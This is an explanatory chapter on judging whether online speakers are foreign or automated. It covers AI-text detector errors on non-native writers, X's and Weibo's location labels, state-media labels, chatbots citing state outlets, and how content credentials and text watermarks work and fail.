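AI-text detectors probably make more errors on non-native writers because many detectors look for predictable wording. Chatbots tend to choose probable words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded that its product made significantly more errors on non-native writers only in texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. That may reassure a university, but few social media posts reach 300 words.

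In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran a much larger test on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, which came from an editing company in versions from before and after a native speaker edited them. The manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 almost certainly involved no chatbot, so any detector that flagged them as AI-written was almost certainly wrong. Of 13 detectors, six flagged at least 88% of the unedited manuscripts, four flagged fewer than 1%, and the other three flagged between 17% and 25%. Editing cut one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

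The bias that Liang found depends mostly on the detector. Park and colleagues used each program as its makers supplied it, and careful adjustment might improve the worst ones. A low false alarm rate doesn't prove that a detector is good, since a program that never flagged anything would have no false alarms. A foreign scholar who writes careful English as a second language has reason to worry about any reader who trusts a detector without knowing its record.

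### Asking a chatbot

Ordinary users increasingly ask chatbots to check facts. Researchers estimate that X users made almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok, X's chatbot, and to Perplexity between March and September 2025, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Some were about who runs an account.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that Grok contradicted itself in June 2025 when users asked whether an account called Daily Iran Military belonged to the Iranian state. The account was posting popular material about the fighting. One reply called it "the official account of Iran's military", and another said it was not. Grok also contradicted itself about a second account with an official-sounding name. Both accounts had blue check marks, which X now gives to paying subscribers but once used to show that it had verified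 the owner.

Grok had no private evidence to settle the matter and could find little public evidence. DFRLab saw the same problem with a fake video of a bombed airport. Grok's answers varied from one minute to the next until X displayed a correction by other users below the post, which Grok then began to cite. A chatbot can therefore help when somebody has already investigated an account and published the result, but most small accounts have no such record.

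Grok has changed since then. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) wrote that research suggests its assessments may be right more often than wrong and may improve over time, but he strongly advised against trusting a single answer about breaking news.

The people who ask are often mistaken in their suspicions too. Botometer, a research tool, let users look up a Twitter account and then say whether they thought it was a bot. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) reports 5,710 such responses, and in 3,528 of them (62%) the user judged the account to be human. These are opinions about automation and don't show where the accounts came from, but they suggest that many accounts that worry people look ordinary on closer inspection.

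### Why a good test still flags mostly innocent people

Suppose 1,000,000 accounts on a platform claim to be local, and 10,000 of them (1%) belong to people abroad posing as locals. A test that correctly classifies 95% of these impersonators and 95% of the genuine local accounts would catch 9,500 impersonators, but it would also flag 49,500 genuine accounts. Only 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts would belong to impersonators.

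The general formula is:

share of flagged accounts that are impersonators = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

*b* is the base rate (the proportion of all accounts that are impersonators), *s* is the proportion of impersonators the test catches, and *f* is the proportion of honest accounts it wrongly flags. In the table, *s* is always 95%, while *b* and *f* vary.

| Impersonators among all accounts | Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Flagged accounts that are impersonators |
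|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 59,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10,490 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10,940 | 9% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% still leaves about half of the flags wrong. If impersonators are ten times rarer, more than nine in ten of the better test's flags are wrong. Nobody knows how common impersonators are on most platforms, so nobody can say how far to trust a flag, even with accurate error rates for the test.

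In the South Korean study of news comments, Kim and colleagues tested their detector on 151 accounts, of which 70, or nearly half, were known trolls and 81 were ordinary users. Its F1 score reached 0.94. They then applied it to 4.05 million commenters, and it flagged 25,381. They removed 1,383 of these because the model had classified none of their comments as trolling, and reported the remaining 23,998 as suspects.

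If the detector wrongly flags one ordinary user in 200, those errors alone would put about 20,000 innocent people on the list. Testing 81 ordinary users can't rule out that error rate, because a detector that had it would probably still get all 81 right. The 81 were also easy cases, since the researchers kept only users whom all three reviewers had cleared.

However, the suspects' daily activity rose and fell with that of the known trolls more closely than other users' activity did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.65), and the user-level detector had not used the timing of comments in this way. The list therefore probably contains many real trolls, but outsiders cannot tell how many. Kim and colleagues published only partly masked usernames. They gave the names to the news site and to the institute that had identified the original 70 accounts, so that both could check them.

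The same problem affects the search for people behind pseudonyms. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match to find, their system could identify about 9% of those users, with 90% of its matches correct. That would require it to wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match. They tested about 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than 2% of its matches would be correct.

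If the platform in the first example put a public notice on all 59,000 accounts, it would wrongly accuse 49,500 people. Many of them would be recent immigrants, people who use a VPN for privacy, and people whose English sounds foreign, because such a test is most likely to mistake these people for impersonators.

An investigator can narrow the same list with a second test. One in six accounts on the list is an impersonator, compared with one in 100 across the platform. If the second test is also right 95% of the time, applying it to these 59,000 accounts would leave 9,025 impersonators and 2,475 honest accounts, so 78% of the remaining flags would be right. This works only if the second test makes its mistakes for different reasons. Russian prompts and a Slavic translation error are almost a single clue, since an Israeli who grew up speaking Russian could easily produce both. Copied articles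 or shared servers would add new evidence.

Investigators can also begin with a network that they have already exposed. If a quarter of the accounts closely linked to it are impersonators, the original test, which wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts, will be correct for about 86% of the accounts it flags. This approach risks guilt by association. In 2018, real protesters lost their Facebook event page because of suspicions about who was behind it. If the investigator is a government that can cancel someone's visa, an investigation can also ruin that person's life without public notice.

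Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatched location as a reason to look closer, not as grounds for punishment, and giving users a way to contest it. X's country label shows only a place, which is a smaller claim than "foreign impersonator" would be. Readers must decide for themselves whether an account's owner is lying, usually without the other evidence an investigator would check.

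## What happens when a speaker's country is shown

On the weekend of 22 November 2025, X added a panel called "About this account" to profiles, leaving users to judge whether a speaker is foreign. Tapping an account's joining date shows the country or region where X thinks the account is based, how many times its owner has changed the username, and how it connects, for example through a particular country's app store. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, soon reported that the panel had been used more than 360 million times, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025).

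### What the labels revealed and got wrong

Some of the new information supported existing suspicions. Darren Linvill and his colleagues had long thought that the Iranian government ran certain accounts that seemed to belong to British people arguing about Scottish independence. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) reports that one of these accounts now carried the note "Connected via Iran Android App".

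Other labels raised suspicions about accounts that nobody had investigated. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *'Based in Russia'*, describe an account called Laure Krause that posts in German about crimes by migrants. Its profile listed its location as "the EU", but X placed it in western Asia. X also placed an account called Based Hungary, which claimed to be in Romania, in North America. Most of the accounts they found with mismatched locations had blue check marks, which an account needs before it can earn money from its posts. Fortune reported at the time that nobody had evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

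X also made mistakes. It listed three NBC journalists in places they had recently visited, and put Euronews, a broadcaster founded in France, first in the United States and then in France. Several Russian war bloggers who posted from inside Russia appeared to be in Ireland, probably because they were using VPNs to get around Russia's blocks on many social networks. X soon withdrew a line showing the country where each account was created, because the data for older accounts was unreliable. Social Media Today reports that Bier blamed an old database process for other errors.

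Ortutay reports that Bier promised the labels would be 99.99% accurate after an update, while Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien quote him as saying "nearly 99.9%". Outsiders can't check either figure because X doesn't publish its method. At 99.9% accuracy, a platform with 500 million accounts would still have 500,000 wrong labels.

A correct label can also mislead people. The Israeli government complained about "fake 'Gazan' accounts", but one of them appears to belong to a man who does live in Gaza. X's panel showed that he connected through the British app store. He posted a video of himself in front of tents and explained that he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to do a master's degree in London. He may well have set up an account with the British store then, and the label did not mean that he was in Britain now.

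Some users made up evidence. They spread a rumour that the Department of Homeland Security's account was run from Israel, although X had never displayed a location for it. NewsGuard found that one user created fake screenshots to make American accounts look foreign. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab worried that the labels would become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with". People have since used the labels against critics of data centres.

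### Who can hide their country

X lets people show a region instead of a country. Bier presented this as protection for people in countries that punish speech, but anyone can choose it, according to the help page quoted by Social Media Today. Users cannot turn the label off, but X shows no location for government accounts with grey check marks, which Bier said was to prevent terrorist attacks on government leaders.

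In *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), Human Rights Watch argues that journalists and activists who have fled their countries need protection too, and asks X to let users opt out. X had not said whether it assessed the risk to these journalists and activists before launching the feature.

The regional option would help our exiled Iranian journalist if they live in Iceland, but readers would still see that they are outside Iran. The operator in Lagos can use it to show "Africa", but that would still contradict their claim to be in Texas.

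Iran's internet controls also made the labels misleading. Iran has blocked X since 2009, so most Iranians reach it through VPNs and may appear to be abroad. RFE/RL's *New X Feature Exposes Who In Iran Is Bypassing State For Unblocked* explains that a favoured few have "white SIM cards", which give them unrestricted internet access. Their labels showed Iran. Middle East Eye names the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, among the officials whose labels suggested that they didn't need a VPN, and many Iranians were angry.

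### How owners and readers reacted

The best evidence on the effects of X's labels comes from Chuai and colleagues, who studied political accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X shows only a user's current claimed location, which people might have edited after the labels appeared, so the researchers started with 2.9 million profiles that earlier projects had collected before November 2025.

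The researchers used language models to identify 261,250 accounts whose profiles claimed a US location and signalled an interest in American politics. X's labels placed 4,100 of these accounts outside the United States, and the researchers randomly chose another 4,100 whose labels matched their claimed US location. They collected 1.3 million original posts and 3.6 million replies from these 8,200 accounts, covering the seven weeks before the launch and the 14 weeks after it.

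A simple comparison of before and after would have been misleading, because political posting rises and falls with the news. Chuai and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the mismatched accounts with the change in the matched accounts over the same weeks. Their model was, in simplified form:

log(expected posts per week) = account's usual level + week's general level + β × (1 if the account is mismatched and the label is live, otherwise 0)

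effect of the label = e^β − 1

The first term allows for some people always posting more than others, and the second allows for news that affects everyone. Suppose the matched accounts fell from 100 posts a week to 90, and the mismatched ones from 100 to 78.2. We would have expected the mismatched accounts to fall to 90 as well, so the label's effect is the drop from 90 to 78.2, or 13.1%.

In the real data, the estimated effect was also a drop of 13.1% in posts and replies. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the labels. The weekly figures before the launch broadly support this, but the mismatched accounts may already have been slowing down slightly. The estimated drop is 15.4% if the baseline is the first three weeks of the study and 11.7% if it is the four weeks just before the launch. A variant of the method that doesn't need the assumption gave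 a drop of about 9%, compared with about 10% for the ordinary method on the same scale. The labels probably reduced posting by roughly a tenth.

### People who had simply moved

An American who moves from Chicago to Toronto and never updates their profile would count as mismatched, as might our student in Berlin. The researchers couldn't ask 4,100 people whether they had moved. Instead they reasoned that an account claiming to be American is more likely to belong to a genuine mover if it is in Canada or Europe than if it is in Africa or Asia. If the labels mainly embarrassed impostors, activity should fall most in Africa and Asia, and it did:

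| Where X placed the account | Mismatched accounts | Change in posts and replies | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 915 | −29.2% | Yes |
| Asia | 1,069 | −24.4% | Yes |
| Australia and Oceania | 139 | −6.6% | No |
| South America | 254 | −4.7% | No |
| North America outside the US | 644 | −4.4% | Barely |
| Europe | 1,079 | −1.0% | No |

More than half of the mismatched accounts were in the four regions where the labels made little or no difference. Many of the people who ran these accounts were probably not misrepresenting themselves.

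Chuai and colleagues argue that if people had merely disliked having any mismatch exposed, activity would have fallen by similar amounts in every country. But that assumes readers treat all countries alike. A real American living in Lagos might expect more abuse over the label than one living in London, and so might post less.

Some accounts may also have ended up in the mismatched group by mistake. A language model read the accounts' claimed locations, and a larger model that checked 200 of these readings agreed with about five in six. If the first model misread somebody in Nigeria as claiming to be in the United States, that person would go into the mismatched group. Since mismatched accounts made up under 2% of the candidates, even a small number of these errors could be a noticeable share of the group.

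### Scammers and propagandists

Before the launch, the mismatched accounts were no more left-wing or right-wing than the matched ones, and their posts were slightly less toxic. But they posted more misleading content, scams and cryptocurrency promotion. About 1.7% of an average mismatched account's posts were clear scams, compared with 0.2% for matched accounts, and 3.8% concerned cryptocurrency, compared with 1.0%. Because scams were still a tiny share of the mismatched accounts' posts, these differences are better evidence of what some of the owners wanted than of what most did.

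The labels also affected some kinds of account more than others. Accounts that had posted more right-leaning content cut their activity by 21.2%, compared with 12.2% for those that had posted less of it. Accounts that X flagged as possibly using a VPN cut theirs by 26.3%, almost twice as much as the rest.

Accounts with a blue check mark cut their activity by only 4%, compared with 21.4% for those without one. Since X pays only subscribers, the accounts most likely to be earning money from their posts hardly slowed down.

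Readers' behavior helps explain this. The average number of reposts and replies per post did not measurably change, and neither did views. Someone posing as a Texan to collect advertising money therefore lost little when X revealed their true location, as long as their posts kept their audience. A scammer may have had more to lose, because victims have to trust the account before they send it money.

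Readers may not have cared where the accounts were based, or they may not have known, because X puts the label on the profile and people usually read, share and answer posts without opening it. Replies that pointed out a false location rose from about 0.1% to 0.7% of all replies to mismatched accounts, so a few people noticed. Chuai and colleagues suggest testing more visible labels while watching for harassment and stereotyping.

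Toxic replies from the mismatched accounts fell by 16.9%, and their replies overall fell by 11%. The researchers also report that the accounts' replies to Americans fell by 10.3%, while the 5.2% fall in replies to people elsewhere could be due to chance. But the margins of error overlap so much that the labels may have had the same effect on replies to both groups.

Some of the decline may have come from suspensions rather than the owners' choice. X had suspended 125 of the mismatched accounts by the time the researchers checked, compared with 14 of the matched ones, but its data doesn't give the suspension dates. The study also doesn't show whether owners moved to other platforms or opened new accounts that didn't claim a location. Others could keep hiding their location by routing their connections through the United States. Philipp Darius, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, expects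 some to do this, although he told Euronews that American IP addresses attract more security checks.

### China's experiment with visible locations

Chinese platforms put the speaker's location next to every post and comment. On 28 April 2022, Weibo, China's largest microblogging site, began showing users' provinces, or their countries if they were abroad. Officials said the policy would reduce misinformation and foreign interference. Weibo announced the change 16 minutes before it took effect, so users had almost no time to adjust their behaviour beforehand.

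*User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (Yang and Xu, 2025) uses data from 165 government and media accounts that the researchers happened to be monitoring when Weibo began showing users' locations. Their software recorded the accounts' posts and the top 20 comments on each about every five minutes, which captured many comments before censors could delete them. For about the first 12 hours, Weibo mistakenly showed locations on older comments too, so the researchers could also see the locations of people who had commented before anyone knew that locations would be public.

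They then compared comments just before and just after the change. Overseas users didn't withdraw. Their comments on posts about international affairs rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post, apparently in defiance, before returning to the earlier level. They commented on other posts about as often as before.

The people who commented less after locations were shown lived in China. On posts that mentioned a Chinese province, comments from people in other provinces fell from 6.10 to 0.42 per post and stayed low. They had written a disproportionate share of the critical comments, so criticism of local governments and events also fell.

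At the same time, replies that insulted people for their home region rose sharply, almost entirely between people from different provinces. Yang and Xu give the example of a user in Fujian who commented on the shrinking population of north-eastern China and brought up the region's supposed mafia. Others replied with insults linking Fujian to fraud. Before the labels, readers would not have known the user was in Fujian.

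Yang and Xu think people stopped commenting because they feared abuse from other users, not punishment by the state. Real-name rules already let the authorities identify account holders, so the new tags mainly informed other readers. The researchers add that fear of the state should have silenced people most in their own provinces, where local officials could reach them, yet local commenters came back quickly.

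But comments by locals initially fell almost as steeply, from 1.85 to 0.15 per post, a 92% drop compared with 93% for outsiders. The argument therefore depends on the recovery, and the study covers only 11 days after the change. The rise in regional insults is better evidence for the study's explanation.

Yang and Xu also studied only government and media accounts, so their data could not show whether critics had moved elsewhere. Li, Xu and Guo (2026), in *Location, Location, Reaction*, compared more than 160,000 Weibo comments from before and after the change. Negative sentiment fell under government accounts but rose under other accounts, especially when users reposted something. Some people may have stopped criticising government offices on their own pages and complained elsewhere instead.

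Experiments by Meng, Cai and Li (2026), summarised by Chuai and colleagues, covered three Chinese platforms and found that showing locations reduced cyberbullying because people cared more about the impression they made. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Yang and Xu's results. People may be more polite in general when their location is visible, while those who still want to be cruel can now insult the other person's province.

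The Chinese and American results are also more consistent than they first appear. Chuai and colleagues studied only accounts whose labels contradicted their profiles. Many of Weibo's overseas users were probably Chinese people living abroad who had never claimed to live in China, so the label did not expose a lie. Showing a user's country seems to discourage some people who lie about their location, but it can also discourage honest people by giving others something to attack. The effect on honest people will probably grow if X puts its labels next to posts.

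Yang and Xu studied divisions between provinces on a censored platform in China, which differs from the United States in important ways, and nobody has yet run the same test on an American network. Still, a foreign scholar who comments on US politics is much like somebody in Fujian who comments on the north-east. Neither is hiding anything, and an angry reader can tell either one to mind their own region's business.

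### Labels on state media

Platforms had already tried a narrower label that names the state behind a news outlet. YouTube introduced notices on government-funded broadcasters in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter began labelling state media accounts in 2020. These labels concern who controls an outlet, and in principle they apply wherever its staff live.

In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (2020), Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross showed people an RT video containing election misinformation. A state media label reduced the video's influence, but only if it was prominent enough for viewers to notice. This matches the result on X, where a label on the profile page had no measurable effect on how readers treated the posts.

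RT's ownership is public, but Jason Ross Arnold and colleagues tested a case closer to a disguised account in *Source alerts can reduce the harms of foreign disinformation* (2021). They attached a notice saying that Twitter had identified a pseudonymous account as belonging to the Russian government. They found that such notices could make people less likely to believe and share the account's political messages. The researchers decided what the notice said, so there was no risk of a wrong attribution, whereas a platform would first have to find out who was running the account.

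The best-known study of real behaviour from this period is by Liang, Zhu and Li, who followed ten Chinese media accounts on Twitter. People shared the accounts' posts less after Twitter added the labels, and the drop was largest for political news. But Twitter stopped recommending these accounts at the same time, so some users may have shared less because they read the label, and others because they no longer saw the posts.

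Newer evidence is less encouraging. Samantha Bradshaw, Mona Elswah and Antonella Perini (2024) analysed 8,071 comments on the YouTube channels of five state-funded broadcasters, including RT, China's CGTN and the American government's Voice of America. They found that YouTube's notices did not change the number of likes videos received.

These labels also depend on who defines state media. Twitter at first exempted publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence and gave NPR, the American public radio network, as an example. In April 2023, Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, labelled NPR "state-affiliated". NPR stopped posting there, and Twitter then dropped the labels, including those on Russian and Chinese outlets.

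### A TikTok experiment that doesn't quite test labels

A state that can't persuade people through its own broadcaster may do better through people who seem to speak for themselves. To test this with videos about China, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, identified 204 TikTok accounts that regularly praised China and weren't known to be state media. About 10% of these influencers' videos had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5% of videos from Chinese state outlets.

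The researchers then built a copy of the TikTok app and recruited about 8,600 Americans to use it for four minutes. They randomly put pro-China influencer videos in some people's feeds and Chinese state media videos in others, while a third group saw only unrelated videos. One person in five had to watch every video to the end, and the rest could skip videos. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about China.

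People who had the influencer videos in their feeds came away with a better opinion of China, including its economy and political system, while people who had the state media videos came away with a worse one. Each extra minute of influencer videos raised favourability by an estimated 0.1 points on a four-point scale, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by an estimated 0.05. The drop from state media was statistically clear only in the group that could skip videos. The group that couldn't showed a drop of similar size but had far fewer people.

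The influencers' success was not due to viewers finding state media dull. When people could choose what to watch, they watched an average of 28% of each influencer video and 27% of each state media video, and both did better than ordinary entertainment clips. State media also made viewers angrier.

The two sets of videos differed in much more than their source, so we can't conclude that people reject propaganda when they know where it comes from and accept it when they don't. The most persuasive influencer videos showed modern cities, electric cars and new infrastructure, while the state media videos that did the most damage attacked the United States or showed off Chinese power. An American influencer who spent a minute criticising American tariffs might have annoyed viewers too. Incerti and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the source from that of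 the message.

The researchers also told everyone in advance that they might see content from the Chinese government, so viewers of the influencer videos had some warning but were not told which videos it applied to. A clean test of labels would show everyone the same videos and randomly add a notice such as "The Chinese government paid for this" to some of them.

Such a test would also be complicated by our not knowing who the influencers work for. Incerti and colleagues classified accounts as "foreign influencers" based on what they posted, not on evidence that China paid them. They estimate that these accounts typically earn between $400 and $800 a month, so some may post about China because it is popular. American and European influencers were about as persuasive as Chinese ones, so a country label might not have identified some of the effective speakers as foreign.

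The experiment measured opinions right after four minutes of viewing, so we don't know how long they lasted. The videos had no effect on whether people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The study does suggest that labelling official outlets leaves the more persuasive videos unlabelled, though we don't know how much of their advantage comes from the missing label.

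### Chatbots that repeat state media

Chatbots can hide a source that a reader would have noticed elsewhere. People who open RT's website know whose site they are on, but a chatbot asked about the war in Ukraine may draw on RT and answer in its own words, perhaps with a small link to RT at the end that the reader may never look at.

In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, put 300 questions about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five European languages. About 18% of the answers cited sources that the institute attributed to the Russian state. The share was about a tenth for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions demanding support for a pro-Russian view. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos and the research company CASM Technology reported that chatbots were citing foreign state outlets without telling users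 what those outlets were.

A chatbot can reasonably cite RT when a user asks what the Kremlin says about a ceasefire, because the user needs the Kremlin's own words and RT may be a good place to find them. Citing RT as evidence of what happened on a battlefield is a problem, because RT might report a Russian victory whether or not it occurred. Readers can discount the report only if they know where it came from.

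Developers can fix this more easily than X can fix its country labels. A chatbot can say who owns or funds an outlet in the sentence that cites it, for example "according to RT, which the Russian government funds", where the reader is very likely to see it. It would not need to guess where any private person lives. The same rule could cover Voice of America or a company's own news site, which would make it harder to accuse the developer of singling out particular countries.

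The developer would need a list of outlets and their owners, and the dispute over NPR shows how contentious such a list can be. The list would also miss outlets that hide their owners. If a chatbot cited one of the 70 invented news sites that the French agency LKM ran, it could not name the owner until somebody exposed the network.

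## What content credentials and watermarks prove, and how widely they work

Readers who don't know who runs an account or outlet can sometimes still check how a picture, video or document it posted was made, using a record in the file. The main standard for these records, known as Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology companies, camera makers and news organisations. AI companies also put watermarks in what their models produce. A watermark carries much less information than a credential but is harder to lose.

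### One photograph, from camera to platform

Suppose a photographer in Ohio takes a picture of a long queue outside a polling station. She uses a Pixel 10, and 9to5Google reports that every photo from that phone's own camera app carries Content Credentials. When she presses the button, the phone does the following:

1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the photo. C2PA (2025) requires two in every record. One lists actions, such as "created", and the other ties the record to the image.
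2. To make that tie, called a hard binding, the phone runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number.
3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored on the phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
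5. It embeds all of this in the image file, along with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to a particular product.

In simplified form:

hard binding = H(image data)

claim = [H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), …]

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

If somebody alters the image, it no longer matches the hard binding. If they also rewrite the hard binding, it no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature fails.

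Software that checks the photo recalculates the hashes, tests the signature, and confirms that the certificate was in force when the phone signed. It then looks for the certificate authority on a trust list. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls a record valid if it passes the tests on its contents and signature, and trusted if its signer also traces back to that list. The difference matters because anyone can generate a key and sign a record with it.

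The photographer now crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the phone's record and stores it as an "ingredient", along with the result of the check. It then adds its own list of actions, hashes the new image and signs again. A reader can see both steps but can't repeat the first check, because the file no longer contains the original image, and so has to trust that the editing program did it properly.

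If she had cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard, it would no longer match its hash. A later program could add a new signature to the cropped version, but its maker would be vouching for a crop made outside its software.

The record is most likely to disappear when she posts the photo. Social media platforms make smaller, compressed copies for different screens, and each copy's data differs from the original's. C2PA acknowledges that platforms may "routinely" remove or corrupt credentials in this way. A platform could avoid the problem by checking the upload and signing its own copies, as the editing program did.

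If a picture loses its record, C2PA's standard lets software recover it from a copy stored online. A watermark in the picture can carry an identifier for that copy. Software can also compute a fingerprint of the picture's appearance and search for near matches, though C2PA recommends that a person review them because different pictures can look alike. Both methods work only if someone stored the record beforehand.

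### What a valid credential leaves open

A trusted credential on the photographer's picture shows which tools signed it and that nobody has changed the file since, provided the tools work properly. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued, after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it hadn't taken.

C2PA warns that provenance alone can't tell anyone whether a picture is "true, accurate or factual". Somebody could post the queue photo with a caption claiming that officials had closed the station to Democrats, and the credential would still pass every test. The credential would help against the reuse of old pictures, because a record can include a timestamp from an independent service. Nobody could then present a photo stamped in March as a scene from November.

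A credential is very weak evidence of whether the speaker is foreign. Our operator in Lagos could buy a Pixel 10 and get the same kind of credential as a Texan. A camera can record where it took a picture, but the person posting it may be elsewhere. The operator could repost a genuine photo from Austin with its record intact, and the accurate location would make the Texan persona more convincing.

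Content credentials don't reveal secret sponsorship either. Even if RT funded the Tennessee video company, as prosecutors allege, the company could have signed every video honestly, and viewers would have learned only which software was used to edit the videos.

This limit is deliberate. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 the standard has concentrated on "machine" identity, meaning the device or program that signs. A separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, designed an optional identity assertion for people and organisations who want to add their names. A newsroom can sign with its own certificate. An individual can go to an intermediary that checks evidence such as a website, a social media account, a professional accreditation or an official identity document, and vouches for the result.

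The reader then has to decide whether to trust the intermediary. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, instructions for widely available checking software, explains that anyone can create such an issuer and have it assert any identity. The software therefore accepts no intermediary as trusted until its user adds one to a list. As with the labels on state media, this leaves the problem of who keeps the list.

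A photographer who leaves their name out of a content credential may still be traceable. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which runs a group working on identity assertions, describes the core standard as allowing total anonymity. But *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that the standard requires a type of certificate that its issuer can always recognise, and that if a camera reuses one certificate, anybody can link all its pictures together. Google gives each Pixel 10 photo a new certificate, which prevents readers from linking two photos but doesn't by itself stop an issuer from recognising each certificate. An exiled Iranian journalist who publishes signed photographs has to trust the issuer not to keep records that could identify them, or hand those records over.

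### Watermarks in text

Most of the propaganda in the earlier cases was text, and a post on X has no file in which to embed a credential. But a model can embed a watermark in its choice of words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, describes the simplest design.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token it might choose next. The watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd.

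Somebody with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the green list always holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a text of T tokens by a person who knows nothing about the lists should contain about γT green ones. The test measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If half the vocabulary is green, we would expect 100 green tokens in an unmarked text of 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens is 30 above that, so z = 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high by chance. This false positive rate is far lower than that of the AI-text detectors that flagged many essays by non-native speakers, because the test looks for a planted signal and doesn't count plain wording as evidence of AI.

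The test is weaker on short texts. A 50-token post with 33 green tokens has about the same share of green as the 200-token text, but its z is only 2.3, and about one unmarked post in 60 would score at least that high. A platform that checked a million unmarked posts of that length at that threshold would flag about 16,000 of them. Editing also weakens the test. If somebody rewrites the second half of the 200-token text, we would expect about 115 green tokens, and z falls to 2.1.

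Watermarking also works only when the model can choose between different wordings. If a user asks it to recite the First Amendment, only one wording is correct, so the answer can't carry a watermark.

### How SynthID differs

Google's SynthID watermarks text by drawing several candidates for the next token according to the model's own probabilities and running a tournament between them, rather than raising the probability of any list of words. Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues described the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024).

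With four candidates for the next token, the software uses the secret key and the last few tokens to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. It compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the higher scorer from each, settling ties at random. It then gives the two winners new scores and compares them the same way, and the model writes the final winner. The real system uses many more rounds. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores, which average about a half in ordinary writing and somewhat more in watermarked text.

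This method draws its candidate words from the model's own probabilities, and its scores favour no word in advance. Averaged over all possible keys, it can therefore leave each word's chance of being chosen unchanged, whereas the green-list method always shifts the odds a little. Google compared user ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no meaningful difference.

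SynthID marks an image with a program that makes faint changes to its pixels. A second program, trained together with the first, looks for the pattern. The mark can survive cropping and compression that would break a C2PA hash.

A positive result shows only that a certain model produced the material. If ChatGPT had marked the posts its users generated for the Burke Institute, a reader could have learned that they came from a chatbot. But an honest post that a foreign scholar had asked ChatGPT to tidy would have carried the same mark. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024 when explaining why it had not released a text watermark it had built. It worried, among other things, that the mark could stigmatise AI as a writing tool for people whose first language isn't English.

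### How marks disappear

Metadata disappears when someone takes a screenshot. Watermarks last longer, but paraphrasing or translating a text can erase a mark that depends on word choice, and heavy editing can damage one in an image. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under assumptions they consider natural, anyone who can make small changes to a text or image and judge whether its quality has held up can eventually remove its watermark.

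People can also counterfeit marks. Adding an AI watermark to a genuine photograph would give its enemies a reason to dismiss it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a bigger gap. A company that runs its own model can insert a mark as the software generates each word or pixel, but a person who runs a downloaded model can leave the mark out. Many open-weight models come without one anyway. A propaganda team with modest skills can therefore avoid marks by using these models, while the people whose work carries marks will mostly be ordinary customers of large companies.

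### What platforms do with the marks

Content credentials and watermarks help readers only if platforms check for them and label what they find. In autumn 2025 Indicator spent three weeks posting 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 correctly, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label pictures from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only what users had made inside its own app.

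Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105.

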